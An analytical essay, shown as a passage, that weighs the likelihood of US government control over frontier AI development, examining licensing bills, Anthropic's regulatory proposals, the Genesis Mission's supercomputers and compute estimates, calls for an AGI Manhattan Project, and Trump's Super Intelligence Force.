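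The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is milder. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors' main difficulty is that the bill as introduced would stop states from adding new duties in these areas. On November 19 Trahan circulated a summary of a version that would keep stronger state laws, but she had not released its text. Even if Congress passed the bill, that would be a very weak sign of a government takeover.

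Dario Amodei has asked for more than either bill offers, and his request has grown. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to airplanes, which need safety approval before they carry passengers. It proposed mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only because of those risks and with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

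In his November 30 essay, he proposed extending this power to training by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wanted risk assessments to cover models that developers use only internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. His proposals would put the government at the top of the scale, as would the permit bill backed by Senator Sanders.

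There are reasons to doubt how much government control Anthropic would accept in practice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a leaked draft bill from the company seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. A developer's call for regulation is also weak evidence of what the government will do, especially when Michael, the official responsible for dealing with developers, has questioned the motives of companies that ask the government to stop them so that rivals don't get ahead. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by six weeks is not a sign of government control, because the company made that decision itself.

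### Telling regulation from a takeover

Five questions separate regulation of releases from a step toward taking over:

1. Has the government published the criteria, so that a company can know in advance whether its model will pass?
2. Does the law name one agency that decides and answers for the decision?
3. Can the company appeal to a court or another body that is able to reverse the decision?
4. Do the same rules apply to every company with a comparable model?
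5. Does the government leave the choice of research to the company?

| | June export controls | Framework finished in August | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No | Yes, in outline | Yes, in principle |
| Named agency | Commerce | Several agencies share the work | Homeland Security | An agency or licensed testers |
| Appeal | Very limited | None announced | Through the courts | Safeguards promised, without details |
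| Equal treatment | No, one company | Can't be checked | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes, above a threshold |
| Research left to the company | Mostly | No known interference | Yes | Yes, but officials could stop a training run |

The libertarian Cato Institute objects that the government's current powers have no such limits. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies have kept their commitments, and there is no threshold for deciding that a company has failed to. The president can call a model dangerous without publishing his reasons, and could use that power to punish a company for being "too woke". The institute also argues that a company has no way to challenge the decision in court. The customer's lawsuit shows that this is slightly overstated, but a plaintiff who can't see the government's reasons is unlikely to win.

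Equal treatment is the easiest of the five to check from outside. In *What Washington must do*, the critic Marcus pointed out that the June letter helped OpenAI, whose president is a major Trump donor. OpenAI's delay two weeks later makes simple favoritism less likely, though it was shorter and came as a request. The department could have settled much of the argument by announcing a technical threshold for all developers. Mayer Brown notes that the department has a regulatory category available for this. Using it would make the export controls look more like regulation, even though they would cover more companies.

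The fifth question matters most for a forecast. A government that fails the first four has an arbitrary veto, which is bad for the companies and for free speech, but one that fails the fifth has begun to direct the companies' work. The first four matter to a forecaster mainly because secrecy can hide a move from vetoing releases to directing the work. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that a government might first require safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. If the conditions for approval are secret, nobody outside would see that change.

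### Whether licensing makes a seizure less likely

A licensing law would give the government more formal authority over AI, but it might make a seizure less likely. Just Security argued in June that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private, one-off directives. Zvi made a similar point before the export controls existed, writing that governments that fail to prepare improvise something worse in a crisis. By the same reasoning, officials who can lawfully stop one dangerous model within hours have less reason to take control of the company that made it.

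A licensing law would also weaken the legal argument for seizure, under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case. If Congress gave the president a detailed procedure for stopping unsafe models, a court could cite that procedure in ruling against a president who ignored it and took over a laboratory.

The history of the railroads suggests that licensing AI models may not prevent a later takeover. The Interstate Commerce Commission had regulated the railroads for 30 years when President Wilson seized them in 1917. Regulation could prevent bad conduct, but it could not make the railroads run as one system in a war. Licensing would likewise be of little use to a government that wanted more from AI companies than they were willing or able to supply. It would also give officials staff, information and experience that would make a later takeover easier to run.

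Licensing therefore reduces the motive to seize a lab out of fear of a dangerous model, but the government may still want a product on its own terms, a motive that came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If a law passes all five tests, the estimated probability of full state control should stay about the same or fall slightly. It should rise if the law lets officials attach any condition they like to a license, and rise sharply if those conditions can include work for the government.

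## How to read the Genesis Mission and other public computing programs

A government that can't get what it wants from AI companies through shares, orders or licenses could try to train its own models. It would need a very large number of AI chips, people who know how to use them, and an instruction to build a general-purpose model. The US program closest to supplying these is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and assigned to the Department of Energy.

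Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", while the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) cites the Apollo program as the inspiration. Only the Manhattan Project led to a government monopoly. The order's instructions are better evidence of whether the government is moving to take control than either comparison is.

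### What the order created

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the energy secretary to build and operate an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI agents that plan and run research tasks, and robotic laboratories. It also includes "domain-specific foundation models", large AI models for a single field such as chemistry or fusion physics.

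The order set deadlines that ran from November 24, 2025:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the mission.
- 90 days to identify the computing available, including what companies could offer.
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models and plan how to add more securely.
- 240 days to review the laboratories' robotic facilities.
- 270 days, or August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge.
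- One year to report to the president, and every year after that.

The energy secretary runs the mission within the department, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates it with other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the daily work.

Companies take part through cooperative research agreements and similar contracts. The order requires standard terms for sharing data and models, vetting of everyone who uses the platform, and "clear policies" on trade secrets and on who owns and may sell the resulting inventions. The department decides the content of those policies. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. This is close to the usual arrangement in federally funded research.

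The order doesn't mention AGI or general-purpose models. It also gives the department no new money and no new power over companies, since everything in it is subject to existing law and congressional appropriations. But the annual report must include any recommendations for new legal powers ("authorities"). A request there for power over private computing would be an important sign, although the order doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

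### What the mission had delivered a year later

The department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video at a summit in Washington on July 22, 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway where researchers can pick an AI model, generate an access key and start work without going through procurement. The gateway offers frontier models, so the government's platform gets its most capable general-purpose AI from the private developers it would need to overtake.

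The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, for work such as simulating a fusion device, mapping RNA structures and managing geothermal reservoirs. The department also announced 278 research awards that day, and the total had reached 297 by October. The announcement uses "Super Intelligence" as the department's new name for AI, so an observer who searched federal documents for that phrase would find many scientific projects on subjects such as enzyme design.

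Congress has been less willing to fund the Genesis Mission than the headlines suggest. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported Kratsios's statement that federal commitments exceeded $5 billion. The Pentagon's share was to be over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). But agencies can spend only what Congress gives them. In late November, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, roughly what OpenAI lost every four days in the third quarter.

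Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can do. He also disputes reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Companies have pledged far more than the Senate draft would provide, mostly in products. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, and includes Anthropic and Google among the other contributors. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports an industry executive's statement that companies were contributing now and expected revenue to follow. A company that stopped would apparently lose only that future business, so these pledges meet the test for ordinary procurement. Anthropic made its pledge the same year the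 Pentagon excluded it, which suggests that the exclusion didn't spread to the whole government.

### Five questions for any public computing program

Governments build large computers for many reasons, and press releases describe nearly all of them as historic. Five questions help to show whether a program could lead to state control of AI development:

1. Who owns the machines? An owner can clear out other users, while a tenant has to negotiate.
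2. Who decides what runs on them? A laboratory may own a computer and still have promised most of its hours to others.
3. Is the capacity enough to train a frontier model?
4. Is general-purpose training an assigned task? Officials have to tell someone to do it, and pay for it.
5. Does the state keep the weights? If a company trains a model on public machines and takes the weights home, the state has given it a subsidy.

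The answers differ even within the Genesis Mission:

| | Lux, at Oak Ridge | Planned center at Argonne | Company models on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | AMD and the department invested jointly | Probably private investors, in large part | The companies |
| Who decides what runs | The mission for about half the hours, AMD for the rest | Not settled | Researchers, within the companies' terms |
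| Enough capacity | No | For a 2025 frontier model, yes | Yes, but the companies control it |
| General-purpose training assigned | No | No | No |
| State keeps the weights | Depends on the project | Not settled | No |

Lux, the first computer built for the mission, opened in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports how its hours are divided. Oak Ridge National Laboratory operates the machine, but AMD paid part of the cost and supplies most of the hardware, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Lux is part of a $1 billion deal that includes a second computer, Discovery, due in 2028.

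The much larger plan at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is less advanced. In October 2025 the laboratory, Nvidia and Oracle announced the Solstice system, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and the Equinox system, with 10,000. The laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* said construction would begin immediately. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but nobody appears to have announced that it is running, and the laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as "being planned".

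In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a center of 100,000 processors, which is probably Solstice in a new form. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expects private investors to put in at least $6 billion over the first 18 months. Argonne also asked who would like to reserve capacity. Investors putting in that much will want computing time to use or sell. Academic users are asking for access too, as the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (2026) did in its reply to Argonne. The more users have claims on the machine, the harder it will be for officials to turn it over to one project.

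### Is the capacity enough?

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A reader can estimate how many operations a computer could perform by multiplying its number of processors by the speed of each, the share of that speed a real training run achieves, and the time available.

A Blackwell processor can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. For Solstice, that gives:

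100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10^26 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If Solstice were built and did nothing else, it could complete a training run of that size in about 64 days.

Advertised speeds can make such a machine look much more powerful than it is. The companies promised 2,200 exaflops from Solstice and Equinox together, or about 2 × 10^16 operations per processor per second. That is roughly nine times the figure used here. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* says the number almost certainly refers to much less precise arithmetic. Using the advertised speed in the formula would give about 6 × 10^27 operations for Solstice.

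The same calculation for other laboratory computers gives much lower results:

| Machine | AI processors | Status | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, Argonne | 2,688 | Running | About 8 × 10^24 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | About 4,000 | Running | About 3 × 10^25 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 | Planned | About 7 × 10^25 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | About 44,000 | Running | About 1.4 × 10^26 |
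| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 | Planned | About 7 × 10^26 |

These figures are rough because the processors differ and El Capitan was designed mainly for simulation. TARA's processor count comes from DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*. Lux would need about four years to match Grok 4's training, or eight using only the half of its hours that go to the mission. El Capitan, which is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, would need nearly a year with all its other work stopped. None of the machines in the table that were running by December 2026 could train even a 2025 frontier model in 90 days.

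Solstice would change that, but its completion would still be weak evidence of the government's intentions. Laboratories normally divide a scientific computer among many projects. If one training run got a tenth of Solstice, it would need about 640 days to reach Grok 4's total training compute. Governments also want machines of this size for ordinary research. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) describes a new Chinese cluster of 100,000 processors that serves climate modeling and biomedicine as well as AI.

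Grok 4 is also an increasingly dated comparison, because private developers have kept adding computers. If the largest training runs have continued to grow about fourfold a year, as they did in the early 2020s, a frontier model at the end of 2026 would take about 3.6 × 10^27 operations to train. That is five times what Solstice could do in 90 days, and the gap would widen while Argonne looked for investors.

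A lack of public capacity isn't very reassuring either, because the government could reserve time in private data centers or allocate chips under the Defense Production Act. Public capacity is most useful for judging what kind of project is possible. If officials announce a frontier project on the laboratories' current machines, observers should doubt it until they know where the rest of the computing will come from.

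### A similar program in 2015

President Barack Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative by executive order in July 2015. It brought together ten departments and agencies, and the Energy and Defense departments jointly led the work on simulation. One justification was China's progress in supercomputing. The order called for much faster machines, closer links between simulation and the analysis of large datasets, and wider access for researchers in universities and companies.

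In his next budget, Obama requested $318 million, with $285 million for the Department of Energy's part of the initiative and $33 million for the National Science Foundation's. Critics complained at the time that the initiative had put existing programs under a new name. The Senate's draft funding for Genesis is larger, but not by much after adjusting for a decade of inflation.

The laboratories eventually got their machines, including Frontier at Oak Ridge, which in 2022 became the first American exascale computer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second). Companies such as AMD, Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the hardware under contract. Government laboratories owned the fastest computers in the country, but the government never took control of the computer industry or told companies what to develop for other customers.

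Anyone who treated a presidential order, rivalry with China and new government supercomputers as signs of a takeover in 2015 would have raised a false alarm. Genesis has the same three features, which should therefore barely affect a forecast now. But officials today have a reason to seek control that Obama's officials lacked, because almost no one in 2015 thought that a private company's computers might soon produce AGI.

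### A science program or the base of a later project

Most of the evidence suggests that Genesis is a science program that uses AI, rather than the base on which a government later builds its own AGI project. Gil has complained that people focus too much on the AI, and FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* quotes him as saying "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". His stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The awards match that aim, as does the decision to use companies' frontier models instead of training a rival.

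There is some evidence for the other reading. The order calls for computing that can support "large-scale model training" and lists national security sites among the mission's resources. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, has the task of developing classified AI. One of the challenges added in July is to speed up the design of weapons components. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes a program, ModCon, whose staff help train and evaluate AI models on the department's computers.

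All of this would help a government AGI project, but a weapons agency with a large science budget would probably want it anyway. The Pentagon's interest looks similar. Emil Michael, who has threatened AI companies with export controls, told the July summit that his department was particularly interested in quantum computing and digital twins (detailed simulations of real equipment).

Both readings can be right at different times. Even if nobody plans an AGI project today, Genesis is giving the government vetted users, shared data, standard contracts with frontier developers and staff who have trained models. These could help a later president get such a project working sooner, though they may not make the decision to start one much more likely. Genesis does less to supply chips, which would probably remain the main cause of delay.

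Four changes would favor the second reading:

| Change | What to look for | Effect on the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training mandate | An order, law or new challenge that calls for a general-purpose model at the frontier | Large rise |
| Dedicated machines | A laboratory gives one training run most of a very large computer for months | Moderate rise, or large with a mandate |
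| Classified sites | General-purpose training moves to a weapons laboratory, and company researchers get clearances to work there | Moderate rise |
| Large appropriation | Congress pays for frontier-scale computers that the government will own | Moderate rise |

A training mandate matters most because the other changes have innocent explanations. Climate scientists sometimes need a whole machine, and weapons laboratories have always done secret work. The energy secretary must review the list of challenges every year, so observers can check it regularly for a mandate. The list grew from 26 challenges in February to 33 in July. Adding a general-purpose model that could compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's would change the program's purpose, while adding a better materials model would not.

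A useful first threshold for the appropriation is $6 billion, the amount Argonne wants from private investors. If Congress provided that money instead, the government could own the machine outright and would have fewer commitments to other users. Even then, $6 billion would be small compared with the yearly cost of a program on the Manhattan Project's scale.

The terms of company partnerships could change with less publicity. Researchers can now use a company's model through an access key, without the company handing over its weights. A contract would give the state two of the three rights that matter most if it placed the weights of an unreleased frontier model on a laboratory's computers and let officials continue training the model without the company's consent. Such a contract could take effect without a new computer or a vote in Congress, and it should raise the estimate more than the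 completion of Solstice would.

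## How to tell a call for a Manhattan Project from a project

Since 2024, a former OpenAI employee, a congressional commission, a security consultancy and several senators have raised the idea of a national AGI project or of nationalizing the AI companies. Making such a proposal takes almost no effort. A government that is building an AGI project has to hire people, find computers and spend money, so those steps are much better evidence of a project than a proposal is.

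### What the calls claim

In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to frighten people first, perhaps by hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project. The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

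Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", although he spends much of the chapter arguing that a government project is the only sane choice. He leaves the project's legal form open. The companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, through a joint venture with the government. His prediction could therefore come true without full state control if the companies kept the final say over training or release.

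Part of his predicted sequence has happened roughly on time. The hacking abilities of AI systems alarmed officials in 2026, but the officials responded only with brief export controls and voluntary measures. This limited response is modest evidence against his forecast, which covers another two years.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) turned the idea into an official recommendation. The commission advises Congress, and all 12 members voted for the report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked for two specific measures:

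- Authority for the executive branch to sign contracts lasting several years with AI, cloud and data center companies, and money to pay for them.
- A "DX" rating for items that AI development needs. DX is the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

The recommendation is vaguer than its language suggests. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thought, but adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken later said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch, according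 to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts. He was right, but the government gave the orders in the Manhattan Project and was mainly a very large customer for hardware in Apollo, and the commission did not choose between these approaches.

Two years later, Congress has not created the program. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, so the commission is still interested in the competition. If the commission repeated its recommendation, the estimated probability of full state control should hardly change. A bill that included funding for the program should change the estimate more.

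*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them, and that the stakes are too high to let this continue. It also examines how a project might handle ownership, funding and counterintelligence. Such planning is not evidence that officials want a project. The espionage claim matters more for a forecast, because officials who believed it would have a reason to move frontier work to government sites even if they doubted that AGI was close.

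Two Senate proposals mention nationalization, but they would only have officials study it, and Congress has passed neither. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a program at the Department of Energy to test advanced models. The program would also develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed likely to arise. Republican Marsha Blackburn's draft of a broader AI law repeats the phrase.

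The idea also has support on the left. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalization, and Senator Sanders already wanted the government to own half of the largest companies. People who want to beat China and people who want to curb corporate power could both vote for a takeover, but they would find it harder to agree on what the government should do with the companies afterwards.

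These calls are not fully independent of one another. Gladstone AI cites the commission's recommendation as an example of growing calls for government involvement, and Blackburn borrows wording from Hawley and Blumenthal. Anyone tracking them should count an idea once, when it first appears, and again only if someone who controls money or contracts adopts it.

### Whether a project is wise and whether it is likely

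Critics have mostly argued that a government project would be a bad idea, not that it won't happen. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, objects that nationalization would put AI under political control. That is a strong reason for citizens to oppose it, but it barely lowers the probability of a project, because political control might appeal to a president who wanted to decide how the most capable models answer political questions.

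The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an alternative in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors from around the world could buy shares in them. More countries would then have a stake in success than under a national project. This too is mainly an argument about what would be wise, but it has some bearing on what is likely. The model needs few new institutions, anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, and a government content with the existing arrangement doesn't have to do anything.

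*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a crash project invites sabotage. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, it would try to stop the project, and could hack the data centers or, in the extreme, attack them. This argument bears on how likely a project is, because officials who accept it have a reason not to announce a race. But they also have a reason to hide a project or put private data centers under military protection, so fear of sabotage, like fear of espionage, could increase state involvement.

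The post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* treats Aschenbrenner's technical premises as believable, including the claim that AGI will be essential to military competition, but argues that a government takeover does not follow from them. Electricity, aerospace and the internet all mattered to the military, but private companies kept most of each industry. One reader replied that those industries had no single hard step that a government could seize or monitor, whereas nuclear weapons required uranium enrichment and AI requires enormous computing clusters.

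The reader is right that such clusters make a takeover easier, but that doesn't give the government a reason to attempt one. In past crises, the US government has usually left companies alone when they were able and willing to deliver what it wanted. The post's conclusion is therefore sound as long as frontier developers cooperate, but much weaker if they refuse or fail to deliver.

Dean Ball's criticism of the commission's recommendation, in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, has held up less well. His doubt that nuclear weapons were a good model for how people would use AGI is still fair. But he also doubted that AGI would need data centers costing $100 billion or more, and expected the next generation of models to disappoint. Companies have since invested heavily on the opposite assumptions, and Anthropic's computing commitments alone are far above $100 billion.

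### The marks of a real project

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Within about two weeks he had the power to put its orders ahead of other war production, and the Army had approved the purchase of a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A government that was serious about AGI would need comparable things, each of which has a cheap imitation:

| Mark | What counts | What only resembles it |
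|---|---|---|
| Director | One named person who can spend the project's money and overrule other agencies | An adviser or coordinator |
| Appropriation | Money for a single frontier program | Grants to many laboratories, or pledges from companies |
| Site | A secure place where the core team works | An online platform |
| Computing | Months of reserved time on frontier-scale machines | Cloud credits, or a share of a scientific computer |
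| Hiring | Power to pay competitive salaries and clear staff quickly | Officials on loan from agencies |
| Technical goal | An instruction to train a general-purpose model at the frontier | A promise to lead the world |

Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, had to define an AI Manhattan Project for a forecasting question, which a forecasting site copied as *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*. His definition requires a single project of about $10 billion. Forcing laboratories to merge would count, as would nationalizing one worth more than $10 billion, but $10 billion in grants to many academics would not. The Genesis Mission, with its 297 research awards, would therefore not count, whatever its total cost.

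*"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* sets much stricter conditions, taken from Aschenbrenner's predictions. At least 200 researchers must move to a secure location, the project must belong mainly to national security, and it must spend a trillion dollars on computing before the question closes. A real project could easily fail the last condition. One commenter thought such a project was already happening because the government was getting big technology companies to buy infrastructure. But the companies keep the machines they buy, so the purchases are not evidence of a government project.

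The technical goal and reserved computing capacity deserve the most weight. Without the goal, the other signs could point to a weapons or science program. Reserved computing capacity is hard to fake because somebody has to give up the use of the machines. The appointment of a director is the weakest sign. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his "AI czar" at the start of his second term, and no project followed.

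A forecaster could reasonably take it as proof that a project exists if the government has set a goal of training a frontier model and has either committed money or reserved computing power for it. The government still wouldn't have full control of frontier AI development until the project's models were the most capable in the country or the project had absorbed most of the companies.

### How large a national project could be

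Berg and Ho (2025) provide a useful yardstick in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025. They assumed that the US government starts the project, pools private computing, and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4% of GDP, would be about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. They put NASA's share at the peak of Apollo at about 0.8%, which would be $244 billion.

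They first asked how much computing the larger sum would buy over three years. A dollar bought about 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second on the chips of the time, and they expected that figure to improve by 30% a year. They set aside 20% of the money for other costs and assumed that a training run would achieve 40% of the chips' top speed. They also doubled the result because developers could switch to faster 8-bit arithmetic. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would then give:

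$244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 0.8 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

They also made an estimate without using the federal budget, by adding up the AI chips that American companies were likely to own. The total was equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote. Argonne's planned Solstice machine could do less than a hundredth of that in 100 days using the same 8-bit arithmetic.

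Berg and Ho did not expect electricity to be the main obstacle. The project would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to move orders forward.

The analysis makes several generous assumptions. It takes political support and ample money for granted, and it leaves out the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause. It acknowledges that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start a project, could also cut off the supply of chips. Developers normally test smaller runs before a very large one, which also takes time. The projected date is now later, because it depends on three years of spending that Congress has not begun to provide.

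Existing federal programs look tiny by this yardstick. The Senate's draft includes $467.8 million for Genesis work, about 1/260 of $122 billion. But the Manhattan Project did not start at its peak spending, so a first appropriation could be far smaller than $122 billion and still be serious. Carlini's $10 billion is a sensible threshold for a single year, provided that the money goes to one frontier program.

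Money by itself would no longer put the government far ahead. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, more than half the annual cost of a Manhattan-scale project. A project that bought its own chips over three years would have to start by the end of 2027 to meet the forecast's deadline of December 31, 2030. Pooling existing machines would be faster, and Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, even without new power plants. An order that moved private computing into one program should therefore raise the probability of full state control more than an appropriation of the same value.

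### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, five days after the White House accord. The name only means an AI task force, because a September 29 executive order told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

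According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Under its charter, as described by the Wall Street Journal, the Force must review how companies and agencies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

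The Force has none of the six marks in full:

- Director. Clayton is a named leader with direct access to the president, but his task is to coordinate agencies. He is a lawyer and former financial regulator who also has the intelligence agencies to run.
- Appropriation. Nobody has announced a budget.
- Site and computing. The Force has no known facility or machines, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that it will not function as an AI research laboratory.
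- Hiring. Kupor's agency can let other agencies skip parts of the normal hiring process, which would help a project recruit. There is no sign that he has done this for the Force, and his years as a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are a likelier reason for his place on it.
- Technical goal. Trump's stated aim, that America should lead the world in the technology, doesn't require the government to train anything.

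The limit to existing authorities is less restrictive than it sounds, because the June export controls on Anthropic also relied on existing law. The Force includes Michael and others who can already put pressure on developers, so it could become a center for tighter control over releases. That would be a different path from a government project.

Its leaders' statements are evidence against a crash program. Clayton did tell the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", the concern behind the commission's recommendation. But Kupor said on October 12 that the United States was already winning, according to MeriTalk, and a government that thinks private companies are winning has little reason to replace them. He also discussed outside security audits whose results officials could check, and he opposed a broad slowdown.

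The most significant related news since October is a second task force, at the Justice Department. A memorandum of October 13 set it up, and the department announced it on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its duties, which include coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommending enforcement priorities and serving as the department's main contact with the Force. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on the task force. According to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*, Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". The task force could help officials punish companies, but not train a model.

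One reason not to dismiss the Force entirely is that the atomic bomb program also began with a committee. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and that the committee at first ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter.

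This delay fits Levin and Maas's argument that a crash project becomes attractive once researchers understand a problem well enough to have a clear roadmap, because money and effort can then greatly shorten the remaining work. If they are right, the Force's technical judgment matters more than its existence. If the Force found that known methods and enough computing would produce AGI within a few years, officials would have much the same reason to act as officials had in 1941 after the British finding.

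### What the Force's report could contain

If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The Force does not appear to have published any of it by early December. Its contents could affect a forecast in quite different ways:

| Content | Effect on the estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A federal program to train frontier models, with its own budget | Large rise |
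| New emergency powers to hold weights or direct training | Large rise |
| A finding that companies can't protect their weights, with a plan to move work to government sites | Moderate rise |
| A finding that AGI is close and that China may get there first | Slight rise, or moderate if the report also proposes a federal response |
| DX ratings or multiyear contracts for AI | Slight rise, or moderate if they serve one project |
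| A permanent AI office with staff and money | Slight rise |
| Outside audits, incident reports and government checks | No change, or a slight fall |

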